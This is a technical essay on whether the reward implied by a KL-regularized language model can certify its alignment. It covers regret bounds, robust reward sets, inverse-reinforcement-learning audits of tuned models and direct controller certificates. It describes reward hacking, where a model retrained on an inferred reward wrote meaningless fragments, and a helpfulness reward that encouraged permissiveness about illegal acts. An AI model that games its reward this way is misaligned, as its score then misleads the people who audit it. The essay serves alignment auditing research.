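Hoeffding's lemma bounds expressions of this form. It states that if a random quantity X always lies in an interval of width w, then

log E[exp(X)] − E[X] ≤ w²/8.

Here X is d/β. The values of d lie in an interval of width 2ε, so w = 2ε/β. Multiplying the lemma's bound by β gives

regret ≤ ε²/(2β).

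For the three answers the bound is 0.0144²/0.2 = 0.0010, about twice the actual regret. The bound covers the worst case, in which the policy divides its probability between the two extreme errors. Here the extremes belong to the second and third answers, which the trained policy gives only 30% of the time. When the errors are small compared with β, the regret is close to the variance of d divided by 2β, which is 0.00055 in this case.

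The factor 1/β acts like a condition number, so the same reward error changes the policy more when the penalty β is weaker. In the formula for the best policy, a difference in reward between two answers multiplies the odds between them by exp(difference/β). An error of 0.02 in that difference changes the odds by a factor of 1.22 when β is 0.1, but by a factor of 7.4 when β is 0.01.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives two answers with equal probability. The intended reward is 0.01 higher for the second answer, while the implicit reward is 0.01 higher for the first, so ε = 0.01. The regret is 0.0005 for β = 0.1, 0.0046 for β = 0.01, and 0.0100 for β = 0.001. At β = 0.001 the policy almost always gives the first answer, so lowering β further barely increases the regret.

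At β = 0.001 the bound ε²/(2β) is 0.05, which is far too high. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound whenever β is less than ε/4, as it is here. Since E[exp(d/β)] cannot exceed the largest value of exp(d/β), the regret is at most the largest value of d minus its average, which is at most 2ε.

To certify a policy over many prompts, we can compute ε for each prompt and average the bounds. But the maximum for each prompt is taken over every possible answer, so one rare answer with a badly wrong implicit reward can make the bound too loose to be useful while adding almost nothing to the regret.

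### Changed rewards with a guaranteed score

Optimality guarantees that a linear controller stays stable under a range of changes to the loop. KL-regularized policies have a partial counterpart for changes to the reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of changed rewards under which a policy keeps a guaranteed score.

Let the changed reward be r − Δ, so that positive values of Δ are reductions. The condition is

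Σ π₀(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1,

and in a process with several states it must hold in each one. The policy's expected reward under r − Δ, without any penalty, is then at least its penalized score on the original r. (Brekelmans and colleagues write the weight on the penalty as 1/β. Their β is therefore the inverse of the one used here, and their condition contains βΔ where this one has Δ/β.)

We can check the result for one prompt with Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Rewriting the sum as an average over answers from π gives

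log Σ π₀(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≥ E[Δ]/β − KL(π‖π₀).

The condition makes the left side zero or less, so E[Δ] is at most β KL(π‖π₀). The change in the reward therefore lowers the policy's expected reward by no more than the penalty already included in its score.

The worst change in the set is Δ = r̂, the implicit reward. In the three-answer example, it lowers the reward of the first answer by 0.0336 and raises the others by 0.0405 and 0.0693. The resulting worst-case rewards are in the bottom row of the table, and their average under the trained policy is 0.0115, exactly the guaranteed score. If the policy were optimal, all answers would have the same worst-case reward. Brekelmans and colleagues call this indifference, and use an equivalent condition to confirm that policies in a small grid world are optimal. The error ε is half the spread of the worst-case rewards, so it measures how far a policy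 is from indifference.

The set is narrower than "robust" may suggest. Lowering any answer's reward pushes the sum above 1 unless another answer's reward rises enough to compensate. Even if the other two rewards rise without limit, the first can fall by at most β log 2, or about 0.069. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Lowering all three rewards by 0.005 violates it, but the policy's expected reward only falls from 0.020 to 0.015, still above the guaranteed score.

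The guarantee holds for any policy π, whereas the stability margins require an optimal one. The set of changes it covers depends only on β and the reference policy. Over the same set, the bad policy (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has a guaranteed score of −0.124. The optimal policy has the highest guaranteed score. A larger β widens the set and lowers that highest score.

Changing the penalty can change this guarantee even when the optimal policy stays the same. Rewarding entropy gives the same optimum as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, but it replaces π₀(y) in the condition with 1 for every answer. With three answers, the sum is then 3 even when Δ is zero, so the original reward is outside its own robust set. Brekelmans and colleagues use this to explain why earlier work seemed to show that entropy-regularized policies are not robust even to the reward they were trained on.

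Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a related result for a broad class of penalties. They showed that the best regularized policy is also optimal, without any penalty, for the worst-case reward. They also showed that for common penalties this reward has the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)] for some function V of the state, which is potential shaping applied to a reward of zero. Every policy scores the same on such a reward, so every policy is optimal for it, not just the regularized one. For a single prompt, the reward is a constant.

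## Could the recovered objective certify an AI system?

Almost any language model is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. A certificate would therefore have to show that this reward is close to one that somebody chose beforehand, and that being this close guarantees a good score.

### The proposal and what it needs

Suppose a developer fixes an intended reward r, a reference policy π₀ and a penalty weight β, then trains a policy π by any method. Producing the certificate for one prompt takes three steps.

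1. Compute the implicit reward r̂ = β log(π/π₀) of every answer.
2. Find ε, which is half the spread of r − r̂ over all possible answers.
3. Conclude that the regret on the intended objective is at most ε²/(2β).

Averaging the bounds over prompts covers a whole workload. Like any a posteriori certificate, this one would hold however the policy was trained.

Anyone who has both models can do step 1 for a given answer by running each model over the text and adding up the log ratios of the tokens. Step 2 is much harder because it covers every answer the model could give. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² possible 20-token answers.

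A certificate of this type needs five things:

- a family of allowed objectives that excludes some policies (the set of all rewards on answers excludes almost none, but the set of rewards within a stated ε of r does);
- an intended objective, written in a form that can score any answer;
- a computed distance between the recovered objective and the intended one;
- a bound on how much regret that distance can cause, which is the job of the factor 1/β here;
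- coverage of the inputs that the system will meet in use.

The cart has all five, because its plant is known and one gain matrix fixes the action in every state. No published work appears to supply all five for a trained AI system. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) comes closest in aim. It defines approximate value alignment of a robot's policy relative to a human's reward function, and looks for short tests that classify robots as aligned or misaligned within set error rates. But it tests the robot against the human's reward and does not try to recover the objective that the robot's policy exactly optimizes.

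### Recovering a reward that the researchers already know

Several groups have trained a language model on a known reward and then tried to infer that reward from the model's answers. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small open Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a classifier's toxicity score as the reward. They then searched for a reward, linear in the model's internal features, that scores non-toxic text from the tuned model above toxic text from the original.

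The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic held-out sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. When the toxicity training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than guessing, so the method can reveal failed training. The high accuracies are weaker evidence about what the tuned models optimize, because pairing non-toxic text from one model with toxic text from the other builds a preference against toxicity into the data.

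Joselowitz and colleagues also trained fresh models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4% before this training, 6.7% after training on the true reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The close match for the larger model is weak evidence for the recovered reward, because training on the true reward hardly changed that model's behavior.

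Sixty passes over the data produced sixty reward models. Eight of them classified text about equally well but gave rewards of different sizes, and some mainly punished toxicity while others mainly rewarded its absence. This variety is a problem for a certificate, although Joselowitz and colleagues regard it as a strength because a practitioner can pick the reward that suits the task. With a KL penalty, the size of the reward affects which policy is best, so the distance to the intended reward depends on which of the eight we pick.

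### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters against a toxicity classifier, with a KL penalty. For most of the models, the share of toxic continuations on high-risk prompts fell from 12–26% to 2% or less. For each prompt, they collected one continuation of about 20 tokens from the tuned model and one from the original.

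The inferred reward is again a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. A Gaussian prior describes the initial uncertainty about the weights, and each pair of continuations updates it. The update assumes that the tuned model's text probably has the higher reward. The data arrive in five rounds, and the posterior from each round is the prior for the next.

The average rewards of toxic and non-toxic text were 1.3 standard deviations apart for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 1.8 apart for an 8-billion-parameter model. The rewards ranked the tuned model's continuation above the original's in 75% and 77% of pairs, respectively. Even the true reward would not rank every pair this way, since the original model sometimes writes the better continuation. On a second task, with helpfulness as the reward, the percentages were 72.5% and 72.9%.

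Uncertainty about the weights shrank in every round. In a separate comparison on the smaller Llama model, the logarithm of the distribution's volume was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five. This model represents a text by 2,048 numbers, so the typical standard deviation of a weight was about 16% lower after five rounds than after one. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether data arrive in one batch or five, so the shrinkage must come from additional data or from the approximations in the method. The shrinkage doesn't show that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, because a distribution over the wrong family of rewards shrinks too.

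Bou and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to train the original model. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And", which scored well. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Training with the rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true reward.

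Pairwise accuracy would not have revealed this problem. In the comparison above, a single round of inference ranked 76% of pairs correctly, against 75% for five rounds. The pairs come from the original and tuned models, neither of which writes fragments, so the data contain almost no information about how fragments should score. Training on the inferred reward then leads the model to write them. The certificate therefore uses the largest error over all answers rather than an average over typical ones, as accuracy does.

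The calibration results also need care. Bou and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.053 for the smaller Llama model's predicted probabilities on pairs. But the model ranks a quarter of the pairs wrongly, and each of those adds at least 0.25 to the total squared error, so the mean for the same predictions must be at least 0.062. Bou and colleagues may have recalibrated the probabilities before scoring them.

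### Rank correlation and retraining

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a more flexible reward. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on each of five known reward models. They then showed a separate network one answer from the tuned model and four from the original, and trained it to give the tuned model's answer the highest score.

If the network can represent any function, the best possible scores are log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This is the implicit reward divided by β, and the likelihood in *The Alignment Auditor* has the same optimum. Both methods use samples to approximate a quantity that anyone with access to both models' probabilities can compute exactly for any answer. The approximation is useful to an outside auditor who can only collect answers, or to someone who wants a reward simple enough to inspect.

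The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89 for the five reward models. Beigi and colleagues point out that a high correlation does not guarantee that the two rewards lead to the same policy. If a recovered reward ranks 1,000 answers in the true order, except that it puts the worst one first, the rank correlation is still 0.994, but a policy that picks the top-ranked answer picks the worst one.

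They therefore retrained the original model on each recovered reward. On average, the retrained models gained 94% as much true reward as the tuned models had, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred their answers in 48% of comparisons. The retrained models still differed noticeably from the tuned ones, with an average KL divergence of 0.024, about half the original model's 0.046.

These numbers measure how well the recovered reward reproduces the tuned model, but a certificate requires the model's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for the true reward. Beigi and colleagues do not need the regret, because they aim to find the features of a reward that a model exploits. Their method takes about 100 to 500 labelled examples of reward hacking, so it cannot easily look for kinds of hacking that nobody has seen.

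### Objectives in plain language

A certificate is easier to check if people can read the objective. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, which describes a reward signal as a weighted sum of a few objectives in plain language. Unlike the methods above, it needs the reward signal itself, along with copies of the model saved during training.

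Obj-Disco builds the list one objective at a time. It finds the prompts where the current list predicts the reward worst, and uses a language model to describe how the answers to those prompts changed during training. It picks the suggestion that reduces the prediction error most. A panel of language models then checks that a reader could score answers from the description alone. The objective must also follow a smooth trend over the saved copies, or the method discards it.

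To test the result, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin trained a new model on the discovered objectives and divided its true reward by that of a model trained on the true reward. The ratio exceeded 90% in every setting, with two base models, two training algorithms and several reward models. But the ratio depends on where the reward's zero lies, which is arbitrary for a learned reward model. For example, if the new model scores 1 and the other scores 2, the ratio is 50%. Adding 10 to every reward changes neither model but raises the ratio to 92%.

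People judged the match to be less close. When shown an answer from the original aligned model, they chose the Obj-Disco model's answer as the most similar of four options 36% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The next best method's answer was chosen 27% of the time. In another study, people who saw example answers correctly identified the objective behind them from four options 40% of the time.

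The most useful result for auditing comes from a case study with an open-source reward model for helpfulness. Obj-Disco reported that this reward also encouraged the model to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". It reported a misaligned objective in 59% of 34 trials, compared with 44% for a fixed list of 15 human-written objectives and 0% for asking a language model to suggest objectives. A method that misses the problem in about two out of five trials can't certify that no such problem exists, but an auditor can run it several times.

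### How well any objective explains a policy

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model had a training objective. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly a policy's behavior suggests that it pursues a goal at all. For a given utility function, they consider policies that pursue it with every degree of competence and find the one that best predicts the actual behavior. The score is that policy's improvement in average log probability over a uniformly random guess.

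In one example, a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because both are equally predictable from the same utility function. Multiplying the utility by a constant leaves the score unchanged.

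For a single decision, the score equals the policy's KL divergence from random choice minus its divergence from the best-fitting goal-seeking policy. The second divergence is the regret divided by β, where β is the value that gives the best fit. It is zero for the 80% mouse, so the low score reflects how little the mouse's behavior differs from chance and is not evidence against cheese as the explanation. A certificate would set β in advance instead of fitting it.

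If utility can depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can reward whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model on goals about its own text. They instead restrict utility to outcomes outside the policy, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. Either approach could supply the exclusive family of objectives that a certificate needs.

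Even then, the objective that best explains behavior can differ from the one that produced it. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for goal regions of one to four squares. As the region grew, the true reward scored lower as a predictor of the policy, because the goal became easier to reach by luck. When a neural network learned the utility function instead, the score stayed high. The optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of only those squares predicts it better than the true goal does.

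The table compares these methods with what a certificate needs. Its last row describes a direct method, which certifies performance without inferring an objective.

| Work | Allowed objectives | Measure of success | Regret bound | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Weighted sums of text features | Accuracy on labelled sentences | None | A sample |
| Bou and colleagues | Weighted sums of text features | Accuracy on pairs | None | A sample, with warnings for unfamiliar text |
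| Beigi and colleagues | Any function a network can learn | Rank correlation, retraining | None | A sample |
| Obj-Disco | A few plain-language objectives | Ratio of scores after retraining | None | A sample |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Utilities over chosen outcomes | Accuracy of predicted actions | None | States the policy visits |
| Calafiore and El Ghaoui | The intended cost only | Upper bound on cost | Yes, by comparison with the best cost | Every state |

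### Objections to the certificate

Since nobody can check 10¹⁰² answers, a practical version would estimate ε or the regret from samples, which can miss the answers that matter. Suppose β = 0.1 and the implicit reward matches the intended reward on every answer except one, where it is 2 too low. The trained policy gives that answer once in a million times. A thousand samples would almost certainly miss it, so the estimated regret would be zero. The true regret is about 0.62, because the best policy would give that answer almost every time.

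Rare disasters pose the opposite problem, because they barely affect an average. If one answer in a million has an intended reward 100 below its implicit reward, it adds only 0.0001 to the regret. A developer who cares about that answer needs a separate limit on how often the model gives it.

Prompts need sampling too. If none of 10,000 random prompts causes a failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of prompts from the same source would. For a service that handles 100 million prompts a day, that allows up to about 30,000 failures daily. The figure also assumes that future prompts resemble the sample, and a user trying to break the system will choose prompts that don't. One remedy is to limit the certificate to familiar inputs and detect the others. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant marker words, their uncertainty measure ranked a marked output above a clean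 one 86–88% of the time, while a toxicity score did so 55–58% of the time. Such a measure can flag unfamiliar text, but a policy can also change its behavior on a prompt that looks familiar.

Behavior alone does not determine the reference policy or β, so an analyst has to choose them, and the choice changes the certificate. In the earlier example with three answers and β = 0.1, the trained policy had ε = 0.0144 and a regret bound of 0.0010. If the analyst assumes β = 0.05 for the same policy and intended reward, ε rises to 0.031 and the bound to about 0.010. Both quantities could be treated as part of the intended objective, which the developer must then state before anyone computes the certificate. This works for a model with one round of KL-regularized training, but it is less convincing when several rounds used different reference policies and penalties, because no single pair then describes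 what the developer wanted.

A reward may fit a model's answers without existing anywhere inside the model. This doesn't affect the certificate, because the regret bound depends only on what the controller does, and a linear controller's gain matrix contains no copy of Q either. But it matters a great deal for prediction. A linear controller's actions in a few independent states determine its actions everywhere, while a neural network's answers to one set of prompts place no such limit on its answers to others. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score describes a policy only in the situations it encounters, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them to different situations. They suggest that studying a network's internal workings might one day identify goals that persist in new situations, though they consider this research to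 be at an early stage.

The most serious difficulty is that developers rarely write down the objective they intend. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe text generation as a decision process with a missing reward, so developers usually have to build one from data about people's preferences. They note that qualities such as helpfulness are hard to express as a reward function.

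A certificate would therefore measure the distance to a stand-in, such as a reward model. If the stand-in is within η of what people want on every answer, the total error is at most ε + η and the regret is at most (ε + η)²/(2β). In the three-answer example, η = 0.05 raises the regret bound from 0.0010 to 0.021. The best policy improves on the reference by only 0.012, so the certificate would not guarantee any improvement over the reference.

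Some uncertainty about the intended reward is tolerable, as it was for the cart's weights. If reasonable people disagree about the right rewards by more than ε, asking for a smaller ε makes little sense. But someone has to measure that disagreement on the answers the model could give, not just those in a survey.

### Certificates that skip the inferred objective

When we know the intended objective and the system well, we can often bound a controller's performance directly. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) does this for neural networks that control linear plants. It represents the network as linear equations joined by a simple nonlinear activation function applied to each internal signal separately. The networks may contain internal loops, and an additional test ensures that each measurement leads to exactly one control action.

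The activation is awkward to analyze exactly, but its output always lies between two known multiples of its input. Calafiore and El Ghaoui replace it with this inequality and search for a matrix P such that, at every step,

cost of the step + γ × (next x'Px) ≤ current x'Px,

where γ is the discount. Adding up the inequality over time shows that the total cost from a starting state x₀ is at most x₀'Px₀. With the network fixed, finding P is a convex problem. The guarantee covers every starting state and, as they stress, does not depend on the algorithm that trained the network.

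In one example, the plant is x₊ = 1.2x + u, the cost per step is x² + 0.05u², and the discount factor is 0.98. The certificate shows that a network with two internal signals has a total cost of at most 1.3006x₀², and its exact cost is 1.0744x₀². The best possible controller, found from the Riccati equation, has a cost of 1.0687x₀². The certificate therefore guarantees that the network's cost is at most 22% above the optimum, and the true difference is 0.5%.

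The network's output is u = −1.217x, which makes the state overshoot zero slightly at each step. For any standard cost with a positive control weight and no cross term, the optimal gain for this plant is below 1.2. The inverse method therefore rejects the network as not optimal for any such cost, although it comes within 0.5% of the best score on the intended one. Some cost with a cross term would make the network optimal, but this is true of any stabilizing gain.

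Direct certificates also have limits. Replacing the activation with an inequality can make the bound too loose, or leave no suitable P, even for a good controller. Training doesn't guarantee that a certificate will exist, so Calafiore and El Ghaoui suggest retraining when the search fails. Hard limits on the control require a separate check over the region where the plant operates. For a two-state plant with a limited control, they estimate a saturating controller's cost by simulation at 1.36, compared with 3.35 for the best linear controller they found, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a certificate.

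A simple direct bound also exists for language models, if the intended reward has a known maximum. The KL penalty is never negative, so no policy can score above the largest possible reward, r_max. With F(π) as the trained policy's own penalized score, this gives

regret ≤ r_max − F(π).

We can estimate F(π) by sampling answers from the trained policy and averaging r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Suppose a programming model gets a reward of 1 when its code passes a set of tests and 0 when it fails. If it passes 97% of the time and the penalty averages 0.01, its score is 0.96 and its regret is at most about 0.04. The bound accounts for unsampled answers, because no answer can have a reward above 1, but it covers only the kinds of prompts in the sample.

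The bound is much looser when the best policy cannot get close to the maximum reward. For the three answers it is 0.05 − 0.0115 = 0.0385, compared with 0.0010 from the implicit reward and a true regret of 0.0005. It also requires a known maximum reward, which learned reward models often lack.

A direct certificate can only check a model against the objective that someone supplies. In the Obj-Disco case study, that objective was a helpfulness score that also favored permissiveness about illegal acts. A direct certificate would pass a model with near-zero regret on that score even if the model was permissive about illegal acts.
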